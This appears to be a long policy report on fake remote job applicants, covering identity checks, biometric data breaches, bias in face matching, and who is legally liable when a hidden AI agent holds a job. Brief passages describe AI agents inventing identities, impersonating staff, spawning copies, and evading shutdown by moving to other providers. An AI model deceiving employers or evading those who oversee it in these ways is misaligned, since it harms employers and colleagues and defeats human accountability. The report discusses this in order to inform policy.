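If people need a credential to apply for work, its issuer has power over who can apply, a danger that Adler and colleagues take seriously. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents, and a private issuer could decide which services may use its system. Large platforms would also have power, because they could choose which issuers to accept for reasons unrelated to workers' interests. Someone who can't get the credential that the main job sites require might be shut out of much of the remote job market without any employer rejecting her.

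World raises a conflict of interest because Sam Altman, who co-founded it, also runs OpenAI, which sells the kind of AI agents that make proof of personhood more valuable. Two of the three corresponding authors of *Personhood credentials* worked at OpenAI, and the paper thanks an employee of Tools for Humanity for detailed explanations. The paper discloses these connections and says that it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system. Its central argument is that people should be able to choose among several issuers, which is also an argument against relying on World alone.

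They also recommend outside audits, published code and storing as little personal information as possible. But each additional issuer makes limits easier to evade. If the job site with a limit of 50 applications a month accepted credentials from five issuers, one person with all five could send 250. Issuers could prevent some of this by checking whether someone had already used the same document with another issuer, but people who chose different issuers to keep their affairs separate might object.

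A voluntary credential could also become compulsory in practice. If many honest applicants show one, employers may start to distrust those who don't, just as Adler and colleagues expect people to distrust unverified agents. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for jobs and 60 are impostors, the rate in Gartner's survey. If 30% of the honest applicants and 5% of the impostors have a credential, the applicants divide as follows:

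| | Honest | Impostors | Share who are impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | 282 | 3 | About 1% |
| No credential | 658 | 57 | About 8% |

An employer might reasonably trust applicants with a credential more. But rejecting everyone without one would turn away 658 real people to avoid 57 impostors. Adler and colleagues want vital services to remain open to people without credentials. A job site could stay open to them by offering a slower way to apply, such as a video call with a member of staff.

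## What do these checks cost workers?

Hiring checks take up honest workers' time and reduce their privacy, and a mistaken result can lose them the job. The loss of privacy is the hardest to undo, because people can't replace their faces after a supplier leaks their face data. Mistakes also affect some groups more than others. Employers can avoid much of this harm by checking fewer people and keeping less data about them, though this usually helps impostors slightly.

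### What a check collects, and who keeps it

A remote check on the Ohio company's engineer might collect both sides of her driving licence, a video of her face and the embedding that face-matching software computes from the video. The company may see only a pass or a fail, while the images can stay with a supplier that she didn't choose and that runs checks for thousands of other businesses.

At the end of August 2026, a criminal service called Nexus began selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that the seller offered Krebs's own licence as a free sample. The record held ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet images of both sides, stamped with the date of a trip in June 2025. Krebs then searched for friends and relatives, with their permission. All nine people he found confirmed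 that they had been travelling at about the time on their images. His mother's licence was scanned within seconds of his, and they had handed over their licences together at a Hertz car-rental desk.

The clues pointed to IDScan.net, a New Orleans company that lists Hertz as a client and says it performs more than 21 million checks a month, or about 700,000 a day. The seller claimed to have been copying new records for over a year, and the number of licences on sale rose by nearly 400,000 in a day. The thieves could therefore have been copying records from more than half of the company's checks, although they may also have been uploading older files. The FBI opened an investigation on 1 September. Nexus went offline soon after Krebs published.

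There is no sign that these scans came from hiring checks. Zyphe (2026), a vendor's account of the breach, notes that the ones Krebs traced came from rental desks and a cannabis shop, and that IDScan.net's own notice mentions names and identification numbers, while the seller advertised images. But employers depend on their suppliers in the same way that Caesars Entertainment, a former client, depended on IDScan.net. Caesars said it had never authorised IDScan.net to keep data from its accounts, and it had to rely on the company's word that the breach should not affect it.

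In November 2025, researchers found about a billion records from 26 countries in a database that anyone could open. According to *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records* (Bîzgă, 2026), the database apparently belonged to IDMerit, another identity-checking company. Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* (2026) reports a count of 88 such breaches and argues that each new demand for ID creates another target.

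People can replace a leaked password, but they can't replace their face, which every future check will expect. A supplier can delete the leaked embedding and switch to software that computes a different one, but anyone with the original photograph can compute the new embedding too. The Philippine privacy regulator has made a similar argument about biometric data in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by global identity platform*.

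Most engineers already have a photo of their face on a professional networking site. Exposing a licence scan is worse because it ties the face to a legal name, a birth date and a home address, and a forger can study the infrared and ultraviolet images. Larry Baldwin, a security researcher whose own licence was on sale, told Krebs that the service also endangered people who need to stay hidden, such as those fleeing domestic violence. Even if they move house, they can't change their appearance enough to fool face-matching software.

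The risk grows with every application. If 50 employers each use a different supplier, every supplier keeps the engineer's images, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The 1% is invented, but it shows why a job-seeker has more to lose from routine checks than someone who opens one bank account.

### Can a job applicant refuse?

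The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. The obvious exception is explicit consent, but people must give it freely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, warned in its 2020 guidelines that employees can rarely refuse an employer without fearing the consequences. Applicants are arguably in an even weaker position, since an employer can reject them without giving a reason.

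Consent is more convincing if the applicant can prove who she is another way and loses nothing by choosing it. In 2024 the UK's Information Commissioner ordered Serco Leisure, under the UK GDPR, to stop using faces and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. The company had not offered them a clear alternative, and it could have used ID cards instead. An employer worried about impostors has a better argument for using faces, because a worker can lend someone an ID card, but it would still have to explain why meeting the worker wouldn't be enough.

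Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to tell people in writing what it will collect and for how long, and to get a written release, before it scans a face, iris or fingerprint. The company must destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company if that comes sooner. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. However, the law allows an employer to make the release a condition of employment, so workers have little power to refuse.

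In the best-known case about workers, Latrina Cothron, a manager at the restaurant chain White Castle, had to scan her fingerprint to see her payslips and use a work computer. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan without proper consent was a separate violation, and White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. The legislature changed the law the following year so that repeated scans by the same method count once per person. At $1,000 each, 9,500 workers would now get $9.5 million in total. An employer that checked faces every week for a year without proper consent would owe each worker $1,000 rather than $52,000.

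Encryption may not exempt a company from these duties. In September 2026, a judge ruled that encrypted face data in Apple's cloud still counted as Apple's under the Illinois law (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). That case is about customers' photographs, but suppliers of hiring checks make similar promises about encryption.

### The orders against World

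World is now selling employers its Zoom badge, which marks a caller as a verified human. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the software compares a photograph taken by the Orb, World's eye-scanning device, with a selfie and with frames from the call. Everyone on the call can see who has a badge and who doesn't. A check lasts 24 hours by default, and the employer can extend that to 30 days.

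Several countries have ruled that World did not get valid consent, often because it paid people in cryptocurrency. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data. The country's regulator confirmed the deletion in January 2026, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' iris data after High Court ruling* (2026). The Philippine regulator ordered World to stop in autumn 2025, calling the payments undue influence. World's developer, Tools for Humanity, said it would ask the regulator to reconsider, and a local representative said it doesn't store, sell or buy biometric data, according to the Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025). In August 2025, Brazil's regulator upheld a ban on World paying for iris scans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order*.

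Thailand banned World's iris scans in November 2025 and ordered the company to delete 1.2 million of them, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025). Thai investigators had also found a scheme that hired people to scan their irises so that others could use the tokens, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics*. DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations* reports that organised groups in Berlin used refugees and homeless people in much the same way. An employer wouldn't pay its staff in tokens, but the fear of losing a salary probably puts more pressure on people to agree to a scan than a free token does.

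Other orders concern what World does with the data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told it to stop scanning in May 2024 because it collected more than it needed. In December 2024, BayLDA, the data protection regulator in the German state of Bavaria, ordered World to provide a proper way to delete data, get explicit consent for certain steps and erase some records it had collected without a sufficient legal basis (*First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation*, 2024). World appealed, and DL News reports that it may keep operating during the appeal. World now splits encrypted iris codes among several servers. BayLDA's president said the pieces would be anonymous if nobody could ever put them back together, and planned to have outside scientists check whether that is true.

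Spain and Portugal suspended World in 2024 after complaints that it had scanned minors. World resumed in Portugal the next year. It planned to reopen in Spain in February 2026 but postponed the launch after the regulator warned that this might break the law, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026). World argues that users control their own data because it stays on their phones. The regulator doubted this, since people can reach the data only through World's app, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026). The regulator also wanted World to consider whether a method without biometrics would work just as well. Colombia has gone furthest, and its order to close World's operations there became final in June 2026, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive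 Closure* (2026).

### Whose face fails

The camera check tested in Brno wrongly rejected 11.1% of genuine sessions, but an average can hide large differences between groups. In 2019, NIST researchers Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. Wrong matches between different people were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. They were most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, although some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. Women and older people also had more wrong matches. Failures to recognise the right person varied much less, often by less than a factor of three. The best algorithms have improved since, so these ratios may not apply to the software an employer would buy today.

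A false match can hurt an honest applicant when a provider searches for her face under other names, because she may appear to be a fraudster with two identities. When software only compares her with her own passport, a false match mostly helps an impostor who looks like her. Suppose a provider exactly meets NIST's limit of one false match per 1,000 searches, and a tenth of its applicants belong to a group whose false match rate is ten times everyone else's. About one in 190 people in that group would get a false match, compared with one in 1,900 of the others. The provider would meet the limit even though that group got more than half of the false matches.

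These checks can also wrongly reject some groups more often than others. When the US General Services Administration tested five commercial remote identity checks on almost 4,000 people in 2024, only two worked equally well for all groups. Some of the others worked less well for certain groups, including Black participants and people with darker skin. An employer could ask suppliers for their error rates by group and refuse to buy from any that don't have them.

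A check can also fail people for reasons that have little to do with face matching:

| Applicant | What can go wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A blind person | Cannot line up her face with an outline on the screen | Spoken directions, or a person on the call |
| Someone with facial paralysis | Cannot smile or blink on request | A choice of actions |
| Someone with a tremor or stiff neck | Runs out of time | No time limit, and a human review |
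| A migrant whose name has several spellings | Records seem to conflict | Accepting evidence that links the spellings |
| Someone with an old phone | The app won't run | A borrowed device or an office visit |

US disability law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for applicants as well as staff, but this helps rejected applicants only if they can reach a person. Shawn DuBravac, a consultant quoted in AARP's *A Flood of Phony Job Applicants Is Creating Hiring Havoc*, expects older applicants to find new remote verification tools harder to learn and the alternative, traveling to interviews, more difficult and expensive. Better cameras will not help people who have no official identity documents.

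### Insulting Kim Jong Un

Harrison Leggio, who co-founded a cryptocurrency company, asks potential candidates to say something negative about the North Korean leader before he arranges an interview. He told Fortune (2025) that they usually panic and block him. He says the request began as a joke, but by autumn 2025 it was circulating as serious advice among corporate security staff, according to Gerut (2025). NDTV's *How A Simple Tactic Exposed A Suspected North Korean Agent* describes a video in which an applicant smiles at first, then goes silent when the interviewer asks for the insult. The test relies on fear of the severe punishment North Korea imposes on people who insult its leader.

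Leggio calls the test seemingly foolproof, but he can't count the North Koreans who passed it. He also can't know whether everyone who blocked him was North Korean, since an honest engineer might reasonably think his message was a prank. Someone with family in North Korea could have good reason to stay silent. An AI agent could also pass the test, since it could insult Kim as freely as the hired Iranians can.

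The test does more harm if interviewers use it only on people who look or sound Korean. They may be tempted to use it on other Asian applicants too, because some impostors claim other Asian nationalities. Human Resources Director's *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (2026) describes three staff at an Australian healthcare company who turned out to be North Koreans posing as Chinese nationals. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are North Korean impostors and 100 honest applicants have an East Asian accent. Even if all ten impostors had the accent too, about 91% of the people flagged for it would be honest.

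US law forbids most employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, and they may reject someone for an accent only if it seriously interferes with the job. Immigration law also lets employees choose which of the acceptable documents to show for Form I-9, and employers may not demand more or different ones because of an employee's citizenship or national origin. If an engineer with a Korean name offers a driver's license and a Social Security card, a manager can't insist on a passport because of the name.

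Looking for evidence that doesn't depend on a worker's origin is fairer and probably more useful. Amazon first suspected its impostor because of a delay in his keystrokes, not his English. An employer could ask every finalist the same questions about past work and investigate any discrepancies in their locations or documents.

### Being watched after hiring

Checks that continue after hiring can make the job worse. In a 2022 review of electronic performance monitoring, Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 workers. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance and some evidence that it increased stress. Most of that monitoring measured how well or how fast people worked, so a short monthly identity check may do much less harm. Recording every keystroke to find an AI agent would be closer to what the review covered.

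Such recordings can also reveal things an employer should not know. For example, researchers have used typing rhythm to look for early signs of Parkinson's disease. A company that recorded typing rhythm to confirm who was typing could end up holding evidence about its workers' health.

In Europe, the law limits how closely employers can monitor workers. The American software company Chetu dismissed a remote worker in the Netherlands who refused to leave his webcam on all day. In 2022 a Dutch court ruled that the demand had violated his privacy and ordered the company to compensate him. In 2024 the French data protection authority fined a company €40,000 for software that treated pauses in typing or mouse use as inactivity and took regular screenshots. US employers have much more freedom to monitor activity on their own equipment. New York, for example, mainly requires them to give new staff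 written notice that they monitor email, internet use and phone calls. An occasional call from a manager is the lightest form of monitoring and needs no recording.

### What workers lose when nobody checks

Weak checks also hurt workers, including those whose names impostors use. The real Andrew M. in the Knoot case, for example, could have faced tax demands for wages he never received. Comparing the hired worker's face with an official photograph might have prevented this.

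Fraud also takes jobs and interviews from honest applicants. Al Pascual, who runs a company that sells scam protection, told AARP that a small business might now get 500 to 1,000 applications in a week, when 20 used to be a good number. He says employers increasingly respond by hiring through people they know. Applicants don't need a face scan for this kind of hiring, but those new to the country or the profession may never hear about the job.

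An employer's losses can also affect its other staff. Cliff Jurkiewicz told AARP that in 2012 his small software company hired an engineer who secretly passed her work to relatives overseas while holding several jobs. Her code was so bad that the company had to pay others to rewrite it, and the business was crippled for about six months. Human Resources Director reported that a North Korean worker blackmailed a large New Zealand firm by threatening to publish sensitive information, but the firm refused to pay. New Zealand's cyber security agency now advises employers to have new remote staff collect their equipment in person.

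### Collecting less

The easiest way to wrongly flag fewer honest applicants is to check late. If the Ohio company put 400 honest applicants through a check with the Brno error rate, it would wrongly flag about 44 of them. If it checked only the one about to get the offer, it would have an 11% chance of wrongly flagging that person, and a manager could sort that out with a call. However, the company may waste interviews on impostors, and it might reject a good candidate before discovering that the favourite was a fake. It can reduce that second risk by keeping the runner-up waiting until the check is complete.

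An employer can also match the check to the job. Someone who will handle customer records or payments might have to attend a meeting, while a designer who sees only public material might just show a document. The check should depend on what the job gives access to, because basing it on how suspicious the applicant seems would bring back the problem of accents and names. An impostor could still start in a low-risk job and move up, so the fuller check has to come before any promotion that brings more access.

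After a successful check, the employer needs to keep little more than the date, method and result. It can require the supplier to delete the images and embeddings within days and confirm the deletion in writing. This prevents later theft of the images, but it also means nobody can re-examine them if a better detector becomes available or a worker disputes the result. The employer also loses the picture it would need for later face checks, unless it keeps one ordinary badge photograph for a manager to compare with the worker's face.

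US employers that examine Form I-9 documents by video must keep clear copies of them. They must keep the form and the copies for three years after hiring or one year after the job ends, whichever is later, which means 11 years for an engineer who stays ten. They can at least store the copies themselves, separately from other personnel files, and not leave a second set with a supplier. A signed digital credential could eventually reduce the need for images, and an untraceable one would reveal even less.

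An in-person check would help people who fail the camera check and those who don't want a company to scan their face. The worker could visit the employer's office, or a local agent could compare her face with her passport photo and send the employer only the result. The US Postal Service already checks identities in person for some federal services. The employer would have to pay for the agent or the journey and wait a few days longer. The visit must also remain optional, because a worker who can't easily leave home may need the remote check.

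## Who answers for an AI agent found in a job?

When something goes wrong at work, somebody has to answer for it, and an AI agent can't. Whether a worker is human can therefore matter even to an employer who reasonably cares only about the quality of the work. The person who lent their name or the operator who ran the agent will usually be legally responsible, but finding that person and getting any money from them is harder than deciding who is liable.

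### If the work is good

One view is that employers should judge the work without checking who or what did it. Companies already buy plenty of work without knowing who does it. A firm that hires an accountancy practice doesn't ask which junior added up the figures, and may also pay for software that does what its clerks used to do. If an AI agent's code passes the same tests and reviews as a colleague's, rejecting it looks like prejudice about how the code was made. Checking for agents also harms people, because camera checks turn away some honest workers and the companies that supply the checks keep images of many more.

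That is a good argument for using agents openly but a weaker one for hiding them, because the accountancy practice has its name on the contract. If the junior makes a mistake, the client can sue the practice, which probably has insurance. AI systems have no recognised legal status, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out. An employer therefore can't sue a hidden agent or hold it to a promise of secrecy, a prosecutor can't charge it, and it can't owe tax. The agent's operator has signed nothing and can read everything the agent reads.

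The company may also be unable to stop a competitor from copying code that the agent wrote alone. A US appeals court confirmed in 2025 that only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work. A company that uses agents openly has the same problem but can plan for it, for example by having engineers write the most valuable parts.

Good work is not a defence to fraud either. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor won public contracts in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The painting was satisfactory, but the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions because a material lie told to get someone's money can be fraud even if the liar never meant to cause a financial loss.

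So the employer mainly needs a known party that has agreed to be responsible, which doesn't have to be whoever does the work. Colleagues have a separate interest in knowing whether a new starter is human. They may spend hours training her or tell her things in confidence, and they might act differently if they knew she was software. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make the similar point that people who know they are dealing with an AI can decide how far to trust it.

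### Liability in the four cases

No court appears to have ruled on an AI agent that secretly held a payroll job. The law on fraud and contracts is well established, but applying it to agents means arguing from cases about human impostors. The rules below are mostly American.

The assisted worker answers for her own work, including any part that an AI wrote. If her mistake injures a customer, the customer can usually sue the employer too. If she broke a company rule on AI, the employer can discipline her or perhaps claim breach of contract. Fraud is harder to show because it requires a deception, and she may never have said anything about AI. US contract law generally doesn't let an employee send a substitute, but courts have not settled whether an agent that does most of a job is a substitute or a tool. An employer can add a contract clause requiring staff to do the work themselves and disclose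 any agents they use. If a worker signs that clause while planning to hand the job to an agent, she has made a false promise that a court can rule on.

A masked worker who lies about his identity to get a salary commits fraud, and often identity theft. US prosecutors have charged more than 40 people over remote-worker schemes, according to Skadden, but many suspects are where the US cannot arrest them. Eight people indicted alongside the Wangs were still at large in April 2026, when the US government was offering a $5 million reward for information, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ's Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026). A masked worker may even have a claim for unpaid wages. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that people working without authorisation are entitled to the minimum wage and overtime for the hours they had worked.

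When someone rents out her identity, she is the easiest person to find. The three men in Georgia who pleaded guilty in 2025 had lent their names to human workers, but using an agent instead wouldn't obviously change the offence, because the employer would still be paying for a worker it had not hired. The lender also signed the confidentiality agreement, so she could be liable for a leak of data she never saw. The operator who made the arrangement with her could face the same fraud charges.

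She probably couldn't pay for the damage, though, because a lender may earn only a few thousand dollars and the clean-up can cost far more. Insurance might cover some of an employer's loss, depending on the policy.

It is less clear whether the employer can recover the wages. The employer could ask a court to cancel the contract for fraud and order repayment, but the lender could reply that the employer kept the code and still uses it. A court that cancels a contract normally tries to put both sides back where they started, so it might subtract the value of the code from the repayment. The lender, in turn, may not be able to claim unpaid wages, since wage law protects people who work and she may only have attended meetings.

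The operator of an unattended agent is the obvious person to blame. Under a uniform law that nearly every US state has adopted, a program can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. Courts are also unlikely to accept that the agent acted alone. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answers. A California law, AB 316, now bars the defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it or that they took ordinary care, according to the website Humanoid Liability.

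A criminal case would depend on what the operator intended. If he gives the agent a stolen identity and tells it to get a job, his intent is clear. US law adds two years in prison for knowingly using a real person's identity in a fraud, though not for using an invented one. But if he only tells the agent to earn money and it invents an identity by itself, as one did during the AISI tests, a prosecutor might struggle to prove that he meant to deceive anyone. The employer could still sue him for negligence.

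| Case | Who answers first | Likely claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted worker | The named worker | Breach of contract, if she broke a rule | The contract may not mention AI |
| Masked worker | The person behind the face, and any helpers | Fraud | He may be abroad under an unknown name |
| Rented identity | The lender, then the operator | Fraud and breach of contract | The lender can rarely pay |
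| Unattended agent | The operator | Fraud, or carelessness if he didn't intend it | Nobody may know who he is |

A person whose identity the operator stole owes the employer nothing, though she may spend months proving that she never worked there.

### When the wages go to a sanctioned country

An employer can be a victim and still break the law. US sanctions prohibit almost all payments to North Korea, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose civil penalties on a company that didn't know where its money was going. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

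When the law firm Skadden reviewed the cases in 2026, neither OFAC nor the Justice Department had taken action against a company for unknowingly hiring these workers. Officials have described such companies as victims. But Skadden warns that a company could face criminal liability if its weak compliance programme led to such a hire, and that export-control law may also apply if the worker saw restricted technology.

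Under OFAC's penalty guidelines, the starting penalty for a less serious violation that a company reports voluntarily is half the value of the transactions. On a year's salary of $90,000, that would be $45,000, which OFAC could then raise or lower, partly according to how careful the company had been.

An employer's legal exposure from hiring an AI agent depends on who ultimately gets the wages. The company has probably suffered an ordinary fraud if the operator lives in Toledo, but it may have violated sanctions if he works for the North Korean government. It can't tell which until it identifies him, which is a good reason to keep the laptop's logs and the payroll records when it discovers an agent. If the company stops the wages at once and its suspicion is wrong, it has withheld pay from an honest engineer.

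### Could the employer sue the developer?

The company that built the AI model is easier to find than the operator and much richer. But it may have had nothing to do with the deception, and an employer that has lost only money would have a difficult case. In most US states, product liability law covers injuries and damaged property but not purely financial losses. The employer would need another argument, perhaps that the developer was careless or ignored reports of abuse. For now, suing under existing laws is one of the main ways to get compensation in the United States, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

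Europe has a liability gap too. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, renewed calls for a replacement. New EU product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under them, so a company that unknowingly hired an agent could not.

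Several American proposals would make developers easier to sue. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates a covered product, for personal or commercial purposes, which seems to include the operator of a hidden agent. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model bill that would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

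The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Its sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text when they released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

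The liability rule, even if Congress passed it, might not cover the most likely kind of hidden agent, one whose operator told it to take a job under a lender's name, because the operator intended that result. The rule fits better if the operator asked for something harmless and the agent chose to impersonate someone. Lawyers would argue about whose intention counts, since the developer presumably intended neither result.

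### Labelling the agent

Employers, websites and banks could also ask software to identify itself, which would spare people some of the tests. An agent identifier is a label or signature that indicates what an AI agent is and who runs it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed attaching identifiers to important outputs such as purchases. An investigator could then link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it.

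In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that each ID refer to one instance of an AI system, roughly a single chat session, because two sessions with the same model can behave differently. They compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history. An investigator could similarly use an agent's ID to look up its past incidents or the agent that created it. If one agent launched 50 others to send job applications, an investigator who caught any of them could trace it back to the first.

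Any program can claim to be a well-known agent, so Chan and colleagues want IDs that are hard to alter in transit, to forge in someone else's name, or to attach to a different agent. Digital signatures prevent most forgery, as long as the signing key stays secret.

Web Bot Auth, a set of draft internet standards, applies such signatures to web requests. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key at its own web address and keeps the matching secret key. Each time the agent asks for a page, it adds

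signature = Sign(secret key, website's name, time sent, expiry time)

The website looks up the public key and checks the signature. The signature covers the website's name, so a copy won't work on another site, and the expiry time limits how long a copy works on the same one. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. The signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but not which customer set the task.

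Delegation records also identify the customer who is using the agent. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues say a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has permitted the action. In their system, the user creates a digital authorisation, which the agent presents and the service checks. People already let one app read another app's calendar in a similar way.

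Suppose an engineer at the Ohio company lets an agent repair faults in one project until Friday. The agent then passes some of the work to a second agent. If *E* is the set of things the engineer may do, *A* the set she allows the first agent and *B* the set it passes on, the second agent may do only what is in all three:

authority of the second agent = *E* ∩ *A* ∩ *B*

The second agent can't open the customer records, even if the first agent tries to let it, because the engineer never included them in *A*. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that cryptography can stop permissions from growing as agents pass them on. But a model may still choose which permissions to pass on, and it could choose badly.

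This would give an employer much better evidence than pointer movements do. The company could see from its records which changes the engineer made herself, which ones her agent made, and what she had allowed it to do. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that these systems were at an early stage and that it was too soon to know whether they would work at scale.

### Who would choose to wear a label?

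Honest operators have good reasons to label their agents. A company that sells a shopping agent wants shops to let the agent in, and an engineer whose employer permits agents loses nothing by declaring hers.

A dishonest operator has good reason not to label its agent, because an employer that saw the label could run the same agent itself and keep the difference between the salary and the computing bill.

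Labels can put honest operators at a disadvantage. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only Manus, the agent that openly identified itself. A Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would instead require large platforms to admit authorised agents from other companies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), though it focuses on shopping and similar activities. Chan and colleagues suggest a mild penalty for having no label. Services would still admit unlabelled agents but limit how fast they could make financial transactions.

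A bank or job site could go further and refuse unlabelled agents, but first it would have to recognise them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that requiring IDs is harder for a service that also deals with visitors who aren't agents. A visitor with no label may be a person or a hidden agent. To enforce the rule, a job site would have to ask everyone for either an agent's label or proof that they are a person, which would bring back the checks on people that labelling was supposed to avoid. An unattended agent would then have trouble getting an account, but a person could still open one and lend it to the agent.

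Refusing payment has the same weakness. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes several new systems for agents that spend money. Google's ties a customer's signed approval to the contents of one purchase, and Visa's lets shops authenticate an agent. An agent in a job earns money instead. The wages go from a payroll department to a bank account, with no check on what software did the work. Banks already require a legal customer for every account, and the person who lends the agent an identity meets that requirement.

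### What the law makes an agent disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers many AI agents, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms that the extra time never applied to the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Both duties are now in force, and breaching either can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

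The Commission's guidelines say an agent should disclose that it is artificial and who it is acting for. An agent that messaged colleagues as "Maria from engineering" would disclose neither. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name. An operator who hides the label on a properly labelled commercial agent may not be breaking this rule, although he may be committing fraud. If he builds the agent himself and uses it for his own business, he may also count as a provider.

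The EU AI Act separately requires operators to disclose deepfakes, and the European Commission counts freelance work as professional use, which this duty covers. An applicant who uses a false face in an interview for freelance work could therefore break the law even if they do all the work themselves. But the Act defines a deepfake as resembling an existing person, object, place, entity or event, so a lawyer could argue that an invented face is not one.

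A lender may be able to stay within the rules on AI messages by reviewing each one before she sends it. Article 50 doesn't require disclosure when an AI drafts a message and a person properly reviews and sends it, so her colleagues would have no right under this article to know that an AI wrote it. The exception doesn't apply if the agent sends messages by itself in her name, even if she could have read them first.

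US state disclosure laws protect customers more than employers. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell goods or services or influence a vote. A job application is not obviously a sale. A freelancer's bid is closer to one, since a freelancer sells a service, but no court seems to have decided whether the law covers such bids. Disclosure rules in Utah and Maine concern dealings with consumers, and a company interviewing an engineer is not a consumer. Illinois and New York City regulate AI in hiring, but their rules cover the tools that employers use on applicants. In most of the United States, an employer that wants to know whether an AI agent is involved has to ask, and then rely on fraud law if the answer is false.

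### An agent with nobody behind it

If a rogue agent with no operator took a job, the employer might have nobody obvious to sue. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that people must still take responsibility for what agents do. "They're created by humans and they're tasked by humans," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The employer could try to sue whoever first lost control of the agent, perhaps a laboratory that tested it carelessly, but would have to show who that was and that better precautions would have prevented the harm.

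The Institute for Law & AI proposes giving AI agents legal duties without legal rights, so that a court could find that an agent itself had broken the law. This would clarify what developers should train agents not to do. It would help employers less, because a judgment against an agent is worth only what someone can seize, such as wages still in an account.

In practice, the firms that an agent depends on would have to stop it. A working agent needs somewhere to receive money, computers to run on and access to an AI model, and each leaves records:

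| Firm | What it could trace | What it could do | When this fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or payment firm | The account holder and where the money went | Freeze the account | The identity is stolen, or the money has reached a private cryptocurrency wallet |
| Cloud provider | The customer's account, payment method and connections | Shut down the rented computers | Copies run with another provider |
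| Developer hosting the model | The customer's account and any stored requests | Cut off access | The agent runs a downloaded model |
| Employer | Logins, the laptop's address and payroll details | Cut off access to its systems | The agent has other jobs |

The wages may be the best lead, since the agent would need them to pay for computing. The bank could see payments to a cloud provider, and the cloud provider could see which computers the payments covered. But each firm has only some of the records, and privacy law may prevent them from sharing those freely. Investigators would probably need court orders, perhaps in several countries, while the agent could open new accounts within minutes.

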